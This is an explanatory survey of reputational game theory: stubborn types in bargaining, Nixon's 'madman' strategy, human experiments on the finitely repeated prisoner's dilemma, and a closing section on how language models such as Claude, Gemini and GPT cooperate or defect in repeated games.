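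| Ann's and Bob's demands | Chance *p* that each is stubborn | Chance that Bob gives in at the start | Ann expects | Bob expects | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 1% | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 60 and 60 | one in a million | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 60 and 70 | 1% | 68% | 50.5 | 40 | 9.5 |
| 60 and 70 | one in a million | 97% | 59.1 | 40 | 0.9 |

### When does the loss disappear?

The table shows an exception to Abreu and Gul's conclusion that delay and waste disappear as the chance of stubbornness goes to zero. When both bargainers are equally patient and can imitate only a type that demands 60 cents, they together lose 20 cents however small *p* is. Levin's notes on the model, *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006), use this symmetric case to show that bargaining is inefficient.

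The loss does disappear if the bargainers can choose from a wide range of stubborn types to imitate. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally patient and some types demand exactly half. Ann can then demand half, and if Bob demands more, her reputation grows faster than his. When *p* is tiny, a rational Bob almost certainly gives in at once. Since Bob can do the same to her, each gets about half and almost nothing is lost. A more patient bargainer gets a larger share. In *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of later work, Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) explain that the result does not depend on which types are more common, or on who makes offers when, as long as both can make them often.

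They also describe a model by Shinsuke Kambe in which players are rational when they choose their demands and may then become committed to them. These players make compatible demands and agree immediately, even if commitment is quite likely. So a small chance of stubbornness can be harmless, but only if people have moderate demands to imitate.

Even a wide range of types does not always prevent delay. In a 2018 model by Fanning, the harm from delay may change at a known future date, such as an election that two parties in a divided legislature might be waiting for. Each party makes an aggressive demand and holds out until that date, hoping that delay will then hurt the other too much for it to continue. A party could offer a compromise that is better for both than waiting, but a better offer also gives the other side more to fall back on if it waits. The delay often remains no matter how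 unlikely stubbornness is.

Alp Atakan and Mehmet Ekmekci found another exception in 2013, in a market where firms and workers can leave a negotiation and look for another partner. If finding a new partner costs almost nothing and each side has one stubborn type, nobody gives in at the start. When both types demand 60 cents, the two sides again lose 20 cents between them. Fanning and Wolitzky say it is unclear whether a wider range of types would limit this loss.

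The option of leaving can also prevent the fight. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel studied bargainers who would rather walk away than accept a stubborn opponent's offer. Imitating a stubborn type is then pointless, because it would only drive the other person off, so two rational bargainers agree at once. This works only if the stubborn types demand so much that walking away is better than accepting.

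Experiments confirm the imitation but not the exact predictions. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2014), in *Bargaining and reputation*, had people bargain with an opponent who might be another person or a computer that never changed its demand. People imitated the computer, as the theory predicts. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, they made its demand more often than people who knew they were facing another person. But many still asked for an equal split, and there was more delay than the model predicts. Another team then let people walk away. This reduced imitation, as Compte and Jehiel's argument implies, but didn't make bargaining more efficient, because people walked away too often.

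### Pretending to be crazy in war

*War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) applies the reputation argument to leaders who might be irrationally aggressive. Richard Nixon told his chief of staff that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war, and called this his madman theory. In October 1969, he secretly ordered 18 bombers carrying nuclear weapons to fly towards the Soviet Union, to make the Soviets think he might be mad.

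Their simplest example has two countries in a dispute. Country A can attack or keep the peace. If it attacks, country B can surrender or retaliate. If B retaliates, A chooses between an armistice and total war. The payoffs are as follows when A is the stronger country:

| Outcome | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 2 | 3 |
| A attacks and B surrenders | 3 | 1 |
| A attacks, B retaliates, armistice | 1.9 | 1.1 |
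| A attacks, B retaliates, total war | 0 | 0 |

If everyone knows that A is rational, there is peace. B would retaliate against an attack, since A would then agree to an armistice and B would get 1.1 instead of 1. A would get 1.9 from attacking and 2 from peace, so it doesn't attack.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that A is crazy, meaning it always attacks and chooses total war if B retaliates. A rational A attacks about 10% of the time, hoping that B will think it is crazy and surrender. B retaliates against 91% of attacks. The chance of war is therefore about 10%, ten times the chance that A is crazy, and both countries are rational in about ten out of eleven wars.

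If A is rational, it expects 2 points whether or not it attacks, because B retaliates just often enough to cancel what A gains when B surrenders. B's expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.78.

In the same calculation, the chance of war is ten times the initial chance that A is crazy, until that initial chance reaches about 9% and war is 90% likely. Above that, B surrenders to every attack, so A gains a point by attacking and there is no war. A reputation for craziness therefore benefits A in this example only if it is strong enough to make B surrender every time, and war is most likely when the reputation is just short of that.

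Military strength matters too. If B is stronger, so that an armistice gives A a payoff of 1 and B a payoff of 2, and there is a 1% chance that A is crazy, war happens only 1% of the time. B always surrenders only if A is more than 50% likely to be crazy.

In Acharya and Grillo's full model, either country may have a crazy leader, who insists on an unreasonably large share, and B can make an offer after an attack. The results for A are similar to those in the simple example. When both countries are very likely to be rational, each sometimes imitates a crazy one, but on average A gets only its peacetime payoff. A does better only if its initial reputation for craziness is above a threshold and B is likely enough to be rational. If B is likely to be crazy, a rational A never attacks.

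B always expects less than it would get if peace were certain, because A may be crazy and attack whatever B does. A reputation for craziness can recover only part of that loss, by discouraging rational attackers. Without this reputation, B has to be tough on purpose, which Acharya and Grillo call the defence motive. If A thinks B is less likely to be crazy, a rational B may have to make fewer generous offers to keep A from attacking too often.

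The crazy types in this model can be rare, but they must be willing to choose total war, which is worse for everyone than an armistice. Opponents may or may not believe this of a particular leader. Acharya and Grillo quote Jeffrey Kimball, who has written about Nixon's strategy and thinks it has worked for some leaders but failed for Nixon in Vietnam.

### Rules that both players can follow

Imitation helps both players when each benefits from the other's pretense. Column does better if Row keeps pretending to play tit-for-tat, and if both pretend, they cooperate. In contrast, Bob is worse off when Ann pretends to be stubborn. If both demand 60 cents, no agreement can satisfy them both, so one has to give in.

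The outcome depends on the game as well as the rule a player follows. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players gain 2 points between them by cooperating, so a rule that rewards cooperation can leave both better off. Ann and Bob already have their dollar, so any amount that one gets above half comes from the other. In many real disputes, people have to cooperate to produce something and then agree on how to divide it. A player with a reputation for reciprocating may still hold out for most of the gain, as in the unequal split that Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem allows.

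A demand for surrender leads to a long fight only if the other side has a reason to resist. Competitors who each meet the chain once mostly stay out, so they lose money but there is little fighting. A single competitor with a reputation of its own fights back, and both sides lose.

Stubbornness is also harmless if both bargainers insist on the same division. In an experiment by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, which Fanning and Wolitzky describe, pairs of people divided the chance of winning a prize. When the prize was worth the same to both, they always split the chance equally. When it was worth three times as much to one of them, people could call two divisions fair. One gave both the same chance of winning, and the other gave the person with the smaller prize a 75% chance, so that both could expect the same amount of money. Agreements clustered around these two divisions and often came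 just before the deadline, and some pairs never agreed.

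## Do committed cooperators exist and last? Evidence from people

A theorist can explain cooperation, exploitation or a long fight by choosing a suitable committed type, so it matters which types people actually meet. In experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a large minority of people behave much like grim-trigger players. They cooperate until their partner defects, even when they would earn more by defecting first, and some continue to do so for hundreds of games.

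### A partner who might be a program

Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model on four groups of people, who each made 200 choices. People in the first group played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new partner for each game. People in the second changed partners after every round, so they could not build a reputation. The other two groups played the same games as the first, but each person might face a computer program that played tit-for-tat. The chance was 50% in one group and 0.1% in the other.

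The *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) gives the fullest account of the results. People cooperated most when they had a 50% chance of meeting the program and least when they changed partners every round. The other two groups came in between and did not differ significantly from each other. By the end of the session, more than 60% of the people in each group that played ten-round games cooperated in the first round. Cooperation stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and fell below 10% in the last round.

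This is roughly what Kreps and colleagues predicted, except in the group with a 0.1% chance of meeting the program. With Andreoni and Miller's payoffs (*a* is about 2.67 and *b* about −1.33), the simple threshold from the reputation argument is 13%. A 0.1% chance is less than a hundredth of that, yet people in this group cooperated about as much as those who had no chance of meeting the program. They must have thought that some of the other people would reciprocate.

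Andreoni and Miller call this "homemade altruism", a tendency to cooperate that people bring with them to the laboratory. The group that changed partners every round showed that this altruism was real, because some members were still cooperating after nearly 200 rounds although they had nothing to gain from it. The group's cooperation rate was below 30% in the last ten rounds. Andreoni and Miller concluded that people's beliefs about how many others are altruistic may be about right, but their evidence comes from small groups, the first of which had only 14 people.

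### Practice has two opposite effects

If people learn backward induction by experience, they should defect earlier as they play more games. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported this pattern in 1986. Their subjects played 25 ten-round games, and the average round in which they intended to defect first fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25. But in Andreoni and Miller's first group, the average first defection moved later, from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the last.

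Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain how both can be true. They re-analysed data on 340 people from five studies, including Andreoni and Miller's. At first, many people switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they settle on threshold strategies, cooperating conditionally up to a chosen round and then defecting. The share of play consistent with a threshold strategy rose from 52% in the first game to 79% in the last.

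People who learn a threshold strategy stop defecting haphazardly in the early rounds, so the average first defection comes later. But once they have chosen a threshold, they tend to move it earlier, because the best reply to a partner who will defect in round 8 is to defect in round 7. The average doesn't show this unravelling until most people have stopped experimenting.

Embrey and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 212 students, who played 20 or 30 games each. The experiment used two sets of payoffs. In the easy set, *a* is 2 and *b* is about −1.42. In the difficult set, *a* is 4 and *b* is about −2.83, so betrayal brings a larger gain and does more harm. Each game lasted four or eight rounds.

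To compare the four versions, they calculated how likely a partner must be to play grim trigger, rather than always defect, for a player to do equally well with either strategy. In the notation used here, this break-even chance is

−*b*/(*N* − *a* − *b*).

It is higher than the simple threshold from the reputation argument because a player who follows grim trigger to the end gives up the chance to defect in the last round. The difference is largest when the game is short and the gain from defecting is large.

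| Payoffs | Rounds | Break-even chance | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult | 8 | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy | 4 | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy | 8 | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The two middle rows are the most informative because they have the same break-even chance, even though backward induction takes twice as many steps in the eight-round game. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them. Embrey and colleagues conclude that people cooperate more in longer games mainly because they have more to gain from a cooperative partner, rather than because they find it hard to reason through more rounds. The five earlier studies support this conclusion. In those studies, each extra round raised the chance of first-round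 cooperation by about three percentage points, but most of this effect disappeared after controlling for the break-even chance.

This supports the reputation argument, in which people weigh the risk of one betrayal against the value of a cooperative partner, and counts against the idea that people cooperate because they can't count to the last round. But Embrey and colleagues ran only three sessions of each version, and the gap in the later games (57% against 45%) is large enough that they could have missed a modest effect of length.

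Cooperation was unravelling even in the most favourable version, which had easy payoffs and eight rounds. Excluding round 1, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier with every ten games. Thirty games were too few to show whether this would continue until people defected from the start.

### Four hundred games in a month

Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore ran a much longer experiment. They recruited 113 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and 94 of them completed the experiment. On each of 20 weekdays, they played 20 ten-round games, each with a randomly chosen anonymous partner. On the scale used here, *a* was 2 and *b* was −1.

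More than 80% of people cooperated in the first round on the first day. Over the next few days, they began to defect earlier, as in the shorter experiments. But after about a week, the distribution of first defections did not change significantly for the rest of the month. The overall rate of cooperation stayed above 84% throughout.

Mao and colleagues explain this by dividing the players into two groups. A majority of 58 gradually moved their first defection from round 10 to round 9, 8 or 7. The other 36 (38%), whom Mao and colleagues call resilient cooperators, never adopted this habit. From day 7 onwards, each of them played grim trigger in at least 80% of their games, although they earned less than the majority on every day after the first.

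The players' own accounts support this division. In a survey after the experiment, 38 people said they had cooperated as long as their partner did and had resisted the temptation to defect first. Mao and colleagues had identified 36 such people from their moves, and 33 of them were among the 38. The share of games in which nobody defected also supports it. If 40% of people never defect first and partners meet at random, this share should be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and it was actually between 15% and 20%.

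A shorter experiment would have overestimated the number of committed cooperators, because many people who later defected before their partners did had behaved just like committed cooperators in the early days. One player described cooperating at first, being cheated repeatedly in the final rounds, and then starting to defect in round 10, later in round 9 and finally in round 8.

### How many committed cooperators are enough?

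Mao and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players to see how many resilient cooperators it takes to stop cooperation from unravelling. The resilient players always used grim trigger. The others formed beliefs from their past partners' moves and usually chose the threshold strategy that did best against those beliefs. With no resilient players, the first defection moved back to round 1 within 400 games. When 40% of players were resilient, most of the others settled on defecting from round 8, 9 or 10, and cooperation was still stable after 4,000 games. Cooperation eventually unravelled completely when the resilient share was below about 10%.

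The simple threshold, above which defecting throughout stops making sense, is also exactly 10% for these payoffs and ten rounds.

A similar calculation, which is not in any of these papers, suggests where the unravelling should stop. Suppose that a share *s* of the population plays grim trigger and that all the rational players first defect in round *k*, where *k* is from 2 to 9. A rational player can defect before the others, from round *k* − 1 onward. This earns *k* − 2 points from cooperation and 2 from the betrayal, or *k* in total, whoever the partner is.

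The player could instead hold out for a committed partner by cooperating until round 9 and defecting in round 10. This earns 11 points against a committed partner. A rational partner will defect first, so the player gets *k* − 1 points from cooperation and loses 1 in round *k*. Holding out is therefore better if

11*s* + (1 − *s*)(*k* − 2) > *k*,

which means that

*s* > 2/(13 − *k*).

| Round in which rational players first defect | Committed share needed to make holding out better than defecting a round earlier |
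|---|---|
| 9 | 50% |
| 8 | 40% |
| 7 | 33% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 2 | 18% |

The required share of committed cooperators falls as the first defection moves earlier, because a player who defects early gives up more rounds of cooperation with committed partners. Holding out therefore becomes more attractive as cooperation unravels, and at some point the unravelling stops. With a committed share of 40%, it stops at round 8. In the stable part of the experiment, the majority first defected in round 8.2 on average.

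The match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that all rational players start defecting in the same round. If they can choose different rounds, there is an equilibrium in which a third of them defect from round 8, half from round 9 and a sixth from round 10, for an average of 8.8. This is close to the pattern in the simulation, where round 9 was the most common choice. Real people started defecting a little earlier, but both calculations explain why they did not defect from round 1.

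Harsher payoffs require more committed players. In the eight-round games of Embrey and colleagues, the simple threshold is 17% with the easy payoffs and 29% with the difficult ones. If a quarter of the population were committed, defecting throughout would stop being an equilibrium with the easy payoffs but not with the difficult ones. Mao and colleagues point out that the share of committed players may also depend on the payoffs, since fewer people may be willing to put up with betrayal when they lose more from it.

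### Would cooperation eventually disappear?

Embrey and colleagues are less optimistic about the long run. They estimated how each person in their experiment learned from experience, then used the estimates to simulate 1,000 games. With eight rounds and payoffs that made cooperation easier, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after a lot of practice, but cooperation was still slowly declining. In the other three versions of the game, it soon fell below 10%. Removing the most cooperative people from the simulation seemed to make only a limited difference.

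The payoffs made a much larger difference. When the simulated people from the easy eight-round game played with the difficult payoffs instead, their cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games, although they started with the same beliefs and learned in the same way.

The two simulations differ in their predictions largely because they treat cooperative people differently. In Embrey and colleagues' model, everyone responds to experience, so even a very cooperative person may gradually learn to defect earlier. In Mao and colleagues' model, the resilient players cannot change their strategy. Their simulation shows that a fixed group of committed players could sustain cooperation indefinitely, but it cannot show that real people would remain committed.

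The experiment is better evidence on whether cooperation lasts, because it found no significant change from day to day over the last 14 days of play, or about 280 games. Embrey and colleagues observed at most 30 games, and they accept that cooperation might settle above zero. So cooperation can probably last for a very long time, at least when payoffs are favourable.

The conditions in the longer experiment were unusually favourable to cooperation, though. Each daily session began with 56 or 57 people, so a player who completed all 400 games would have met each of the others about seven times. Players could not recognize each other, but they could have worked out that they were meeting the same people again, and might then have worried that defecting early would make the whole group less cooperative. Some players said that cooperating was in their own interest because the experiment was so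 long.

The resilient players also gave up very little money in each game. People earned $4.47 on average for a day's 200 rounds, so defecting on a cooperator gained them only about a cent. Resisting that temptation hundreds of times is impressive, but it is little evidence of whether they would resist a single temptation of a thousand dollars.

### Do people reason as the model assumes?

A rational player in the 1982 model needs an accurate idea of what partners are likely to do, and people seem to be fairly good at forming one. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2024) asked people what they expected from their partners during repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Participants' beliefs were generally accurate, and most of their strategies made sense given those beliefs.

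People's mistaken beliefs about others tended to favour cooperation. An earlier version of *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2021) reports that people in games with a known last round were slightly too optimistic about their partners towards the end. It also reports that people overestimated how many others shared their strategy and underestimated how many used less cooperative ones. A player who plans to start defecting in round 9, and thinks most others will too, may be slow to notice that many now start in round 8.

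People do not seem to reason through many layers of belief. In an experiment by John Kagel and Peter McGee, which Embrey and colleagues describe, people played in teams of two and discussed their moves. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and to defect one round earlier, without considering that their opponents might be doing the same. This is a single step of backward induction. People repeat it slowly as they gain experience, which may explain why cooperation takes so many games to unravel.

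Caleb Cox and colleagues tested the role of reputation more directly in 2015. In their game, one player moved first in each round and could see how the second had behaved in an earlier experiment. People cooperated more when this history was revealed, whereas cooperation should collapse if players cooperate only to hide their type. Cox and colleagues explained this with a simpler model, in which people decide how long to cooperate from a naive guess about their partner and do not consider what the partner believes about them.

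These results are consistent with the simpler part of the reputation argument, since people cooperate more when they think their partner is likely to reciprocate. But there is little sign of the elaborate reasoning that sustains cooperation in Kreps and colleagues' three-state and four-state examples, where both players know that neither is committed.

### Are these people irrational?

In the 1982 model, a tit-for-tat player follows the rule even when breaking it would earn more. Real people who cooperate may instead care about fairness or the other player, or simply enjoy cooperating. Some of the resilient cooperators in the long experiment said they wanted a good outcome for both players, some mentioned fairness or guilt, and some thought cooperation would benefit them in the long run. Others said only that this was how they had chosen to play.

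Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) argue in *Building rational cooperation* that a taste for cooperation can be rational. Choices are rational if they fit a consistent set of preferences, which need not be only about money. In their model, people differ in how much they like to cooperate, and most like it more when the other player is likely to cooperate too. Such conditional cooperators are irrational only in the sense that they don't maximize their own earnings.

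A fixed rule and a taste for cooperation produce similar behaviour in an ordinary game, but different behaviour when the stakes change. To tell the two apart, Chakraborty (2023), in *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 90 students play five-round games in which the payoffs shrank after each round. For one group, each round's payoffs were three quarters of the previous round's. For the other, they were a quarter, so by round 5 a player gained less than one Canadian cent by defecting against a cooperator.

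When payoffs shrank quickly, fewer people cooperated in round 1 (27% against 41%), because they had less future cooperation to protect, but more cooperated in round 5, the last round (23% against 12%). Purely selfish players who make no mistakes would never cooperate in the last round, however small the stakes. People who like to cooperate will do so when it costs them almost nothing. If both players had cooperated in round 4 of the quickly shrinking game, people cooperated again in round 5 in 93% of cases.

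Chakraborty used a statistical model to estimate what motivated each person. It classified 40–49% of people as selfish and 36–45% as efficiency-seeking, meaning they got extra satisfaction when both players cooperated. Another 6–20% were altruists, who cared about how much the other player earned. At most 4% felt a duty to cooperate whatever the other player did. Of the 47 people whose responses Chakraborty could classify this way in the quickly shrinking game, only two cooperated unconditionally.

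The efficiency-seekers' commitment to cooperation is limited. Chakraborty estimated that their extra satisfaction was worth about half of what a player gained by defecting on a cooperator at full stakes. A typical efficiency-seeker would therefore defect in the last round of an ordinary five-round game, where the payoffs don't shrink, and would cooperate only if the gain from defecting were less than about half its full size.

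This matters for the theory because if everyone were known to be like this, they would defect throughout, like the slightly nicer players of Weinstein and Yildiz. The 1982 result requires some chance that a player's partner will start by cooperating, whatever that partner expects. Most of Chakraborty's cooperative people do not seem that committed. The resilient cooperators of Mao and colleagues come closer, though they played for smaller stakes.

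People also cooperate for strategic reasons. In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens (2012) separated the two motives by letting people know whether the current round was the last. Someone who cooperates only to encourage future cooperation should stop in a round they know is the last, while someone who likes to reciprocate should continue. Embrey and colleagues report that strategic motives explained most of the cooperation in this experiment and a later one, which is consistent with the reputation argument.

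### Can a type that earns less survive?

In a population where partners meet at random, a committed cooperator can never do better than a rational player, who could always copy the cooperator's strategy. In the equilibrium calculated above, where 40% of players are committed, rational players earn 8.6 points per game and committed players 8.1. If people gradually adopt the habits of those who earn more, the committed share should shrink. Once it fell below the critical level, it could no longer prevent complete unravelling.

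Laboratory experiments cannot show whether this happens over generations, because people arrive with their habits already formed and nobody has to leave for earning too little. But the two types' earnings differ only slightly in this example, and a committed player earns 10 points with another committed player, compared with about 6.8 with a rational one. If committed players met each other 51% of the time instead of 40%, the two types would earn the same, assuming rational players still defected at the same point. A modest tendency for cooperative people to find each other could keep them from dying out.

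In *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* (2024), groups made up only of people who cared about others sustained high levels of cooperation in games without a known last round. In an experiment by Frédéric Schneider and Roberto Weber, which Embrey and colleagues describe, people could choose how long to stay with a partner. Conditional cooperators were more likely to choose long relationships, and people cooperated more in long relationships they had chosen than in equally long ones the experimenters imposed.

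The freedom to choose partners does not always raise cooperation overall. Esther Hauk and Rosemarie Nagel let people skip a game and take a sure payoff that was better than mutual defection. Those who chose to play cooperated much more than people who had no choice. But some pairs who might have cooperated never played, and when Hauk and Nagel counted these pairs, total cooperation was no higher than when people had to play. It was lower when both players had to agree to play.

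People can also learn about each other at little risk by starting with small stakes. Andreoni and Samuelson had people play the prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner and varied how much of the money was at stake each time. As their theory predicted, people earned more when the second game was worth more than the first, and they earned the most when it was worth one and a half to two times as much. With a small first game, a cooperative person risks less on a stranger and can cooperate for more once the stranger has reciprocated. But the first game can't be too small, because a selfish player would then give up little by pretending to be cooperative.

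*Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* (Guttman, 1996) includes rational players in an evolutionary model of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The uncertainty about types that Kreps and colleagues had assumed then arises within the model. The model predicts that people will cooperate more in societies where they relocate less often. This seems plausible, since people who stay put have more chance to learn whom they can trust and to keep dealing with them. The experiments described here do not test this prediction, because their players were anonymous and could not carry a good reputation from one game to the next.

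## Do AI agents behave like the players in these models?

In ten-round games, most people either cooperate as long as their partner does or learn to defect a round or two before the end. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, vary more. Some often cooperate even in the last round, some cooperate until the last round and then always defect, and some hardly cooperate at all. A model's play also depends on the wording of the rules, and the next version of the same model may play quite differently.

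### Three ways to play ten rounds

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. Ten of the games are about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. On the scale used here, *a* is 2 and *b* is −0.5.

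The models received the rules as ordinary text, with neutral letters such as J and F for the two moves. The text included the number of rounds (ten, all with the same player), the current round and what had happened so far. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated, in percent.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
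|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

These figures combine all the ten-round cooperation games, not only the prisoner's dilemma. Except for GPT-5 Nano, the four models in the table played only against fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat, always defect and a program that moved at random. They met each program once in each game, so the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from 72 games and those for Gemini 3 Pro from 61. The experiment therefore shows how each of the four responds to simple opponents, but not whether two of them would keep cooperating with each other.

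### Cooperating in the last round

Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest to a committed type. It played nearly tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round of every game and then mostly copying its opponent. It cooperated in only 41 of 72 final rounds, but many of its defections there were probably retaliation rather than a response to the end of the game. It cooperated no more often in round 9, and its opponents had defected in more than a quarter of the earlier rounds.

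*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) gives clearer evidence because it separates generous partners from extortionate ones. With generous partners, Claude 4.6 Sonnet always cooperated in the last round and GPT 5.2 always defected. With extortionate partners, the models generally defected in the last round.

A player who cooperates in the last round may be committed to reciprocating, or may not have worked out that nothing comes after it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found what looks like the second case in Qwen 2.5, an older family of models from Alibaba. In Teo's game, four players each decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so the group makes a net gain of 0.6, but the contributor loses 0.6.

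When people played this game for ten rounds, their average contribution fell by about 0.9 tokens per round, whereas the average contributions of models of every size rose slightly. The largest Qwen model gave between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But when told that the current round was the last, it gave its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings Teo tried. Teo concludes that the model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation, but did not reason back from the last round.

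The same explanation is less likely for Claude, whose written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the final round. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that it may not be inclined to use backward induction in these games. Which is true need not matter to an opponent, because in the 1982 model Column benefits when Row cooperates, whatever Row's reasons.

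An agent's reason for cooperating matters if the stakes rise, but here they were tiny. Against tit-for-tat in the standard game, a player scores 30 by always cooperating and 32 by defecting only in round 10. Giving up 2 hypothetical points is very weak evidence that an agent is committed to cooperating.

### Defecting only at the end

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round 9 and in none in round 10. Affonso compares this with the reputation argument of Kreps and colleagues, in which a rational player imitates a cooperator until near the end of the game. The written reasoning partly fits this comparison, since the Gemini 3 models often used the words "trust" and "reputation" through round 9 and then switched to "strategic" and "defect".

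But an imitator cooperates to influence what the other player believes, and Gemini 3 Pro's opponents were fixed programs that had no beliefs. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth is also the best reply to tit-for-tat, so a player who merely expects the opponent to reciprocate would do the same without trying to build a reputation. Such a player is closer to Column than to Row in the 1982 model. To tell the two kinds of player apart, an experimenter would have to vary what the opponent knows about Gemini and see whether Gemini's play changes.

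Many people played similarly early in Mao and colleagues' month-long experiment, before they learned to defect in rounds 9 and 8. Gemini 3 Pro took the first step of backward induction but apparently not the second. It began every game with no memory of earlier ones, so it could not learn from other players' early defections as people do.

GPT-4.1, an earlier-generation OpenAI model, played much the same way, so the sudden drop in round 10 is not limited to Google's models.

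### Does a known last round make a difference?

GPT-5 Nano's moves match backward induction, but that does not show the model reasons that way. It may instead treat each round as a separate game and choose the move that is better whatever the other player does, which is how Affonso describes it. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 14 points, while cooperating until the last round would earn 32. By the simple threshold from the reputation argument, always defecting is a mistake here if the chance of meeting a grim-trigger player is above about 5%.

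When nobody knows which round is last, a player who defected because of backward induction may begin to cooperate, while a player who defects out of habit will keep defecting.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang compared the two kinds of game in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), which shares its title with the 2008 paper on costly memory. They took an experiment first run on people and repeated it with six language models. Some games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. Others continued after each round with a fixed chance, chosen to make the average length the same. The table shows how often players cooperated, in percent.

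| Player | Exactly 1 round | 0% chance of another round | Exactly 4 rounds | 75% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3 | 9.2 | 21.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 31.2 | 46.9 | 36.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5 | 100 | 30.5 | 98.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0 | 62.5 | 40.6 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 21.1 | 13.5 |
| o1 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

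OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length before answering, almost always defected in both kinds of game. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 54%, as it is in the last column. Always defecting is also an equilibrium there, so the two models were not necessarily making a mistake, but backward induction cannot explain why they defected there.

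The first two columns describe the same game, since a zero chance of another round means exactly one round. People treated them alike, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 37.5% of the time with the one-round wording and always with the zero-chance wording. Mentioning another round seems to have led the model to cooperate, even though the stated chance of one was zero.

How players communicate can matter just as much. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports on ten-round games between two copies of DeepSeek-V3 with selfish personalities. The model cooperated in 18% of final rounds when the players could exchange ordinary sentences, and in at least 88% when they could exchange only numbers. A committed type should follow the same strategy in both cases.

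Other language models do respond sensibly to how long the game is likely to last. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments between language models and well-known programs such as tit-for-tat. They told the language models the chance that the game would end after each round. The payoffs were the same as in Affonso's standard version, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half.

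| Chance that the game ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o Mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated when the game was likely to last long enough to make cooperation an equilibrium and almost never when it wasn't, while GPT-4o Mini cooperated regardless. Between phases of each tournament, strategies that scored above average gained copies and the others lost them. When the game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o Mini went from two copies to three. When the chance was 75%, it had died out by the third phase, and Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places. They ran each tournament only once, but the result illustrates how much a committed cooperator's survival can depend on the length of the game.

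### When the players don't know the length

An experiment can test backward induction only if the players know which round is last. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected an earlier version of their paper that had overlooked this. Seven models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma, and the earlier version compared their cooperation with the prediction that rational players always defect. But the models saw only the current round number and did not know when the game would end, so their high rate of cooperation was not evidence that they had departed from rational play.

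The audit also found that the software had miscounted empty answers as defections. Some models had returned empty answers because they used up their word limit on hidden reasoning. This accounted for 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by Kimi K2, a Chinese model. The error made cooperation appear to unravel, falling to 76% in the later rounds. Once Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed the empty answers, cooperation was still about 90% in the last five rounds.

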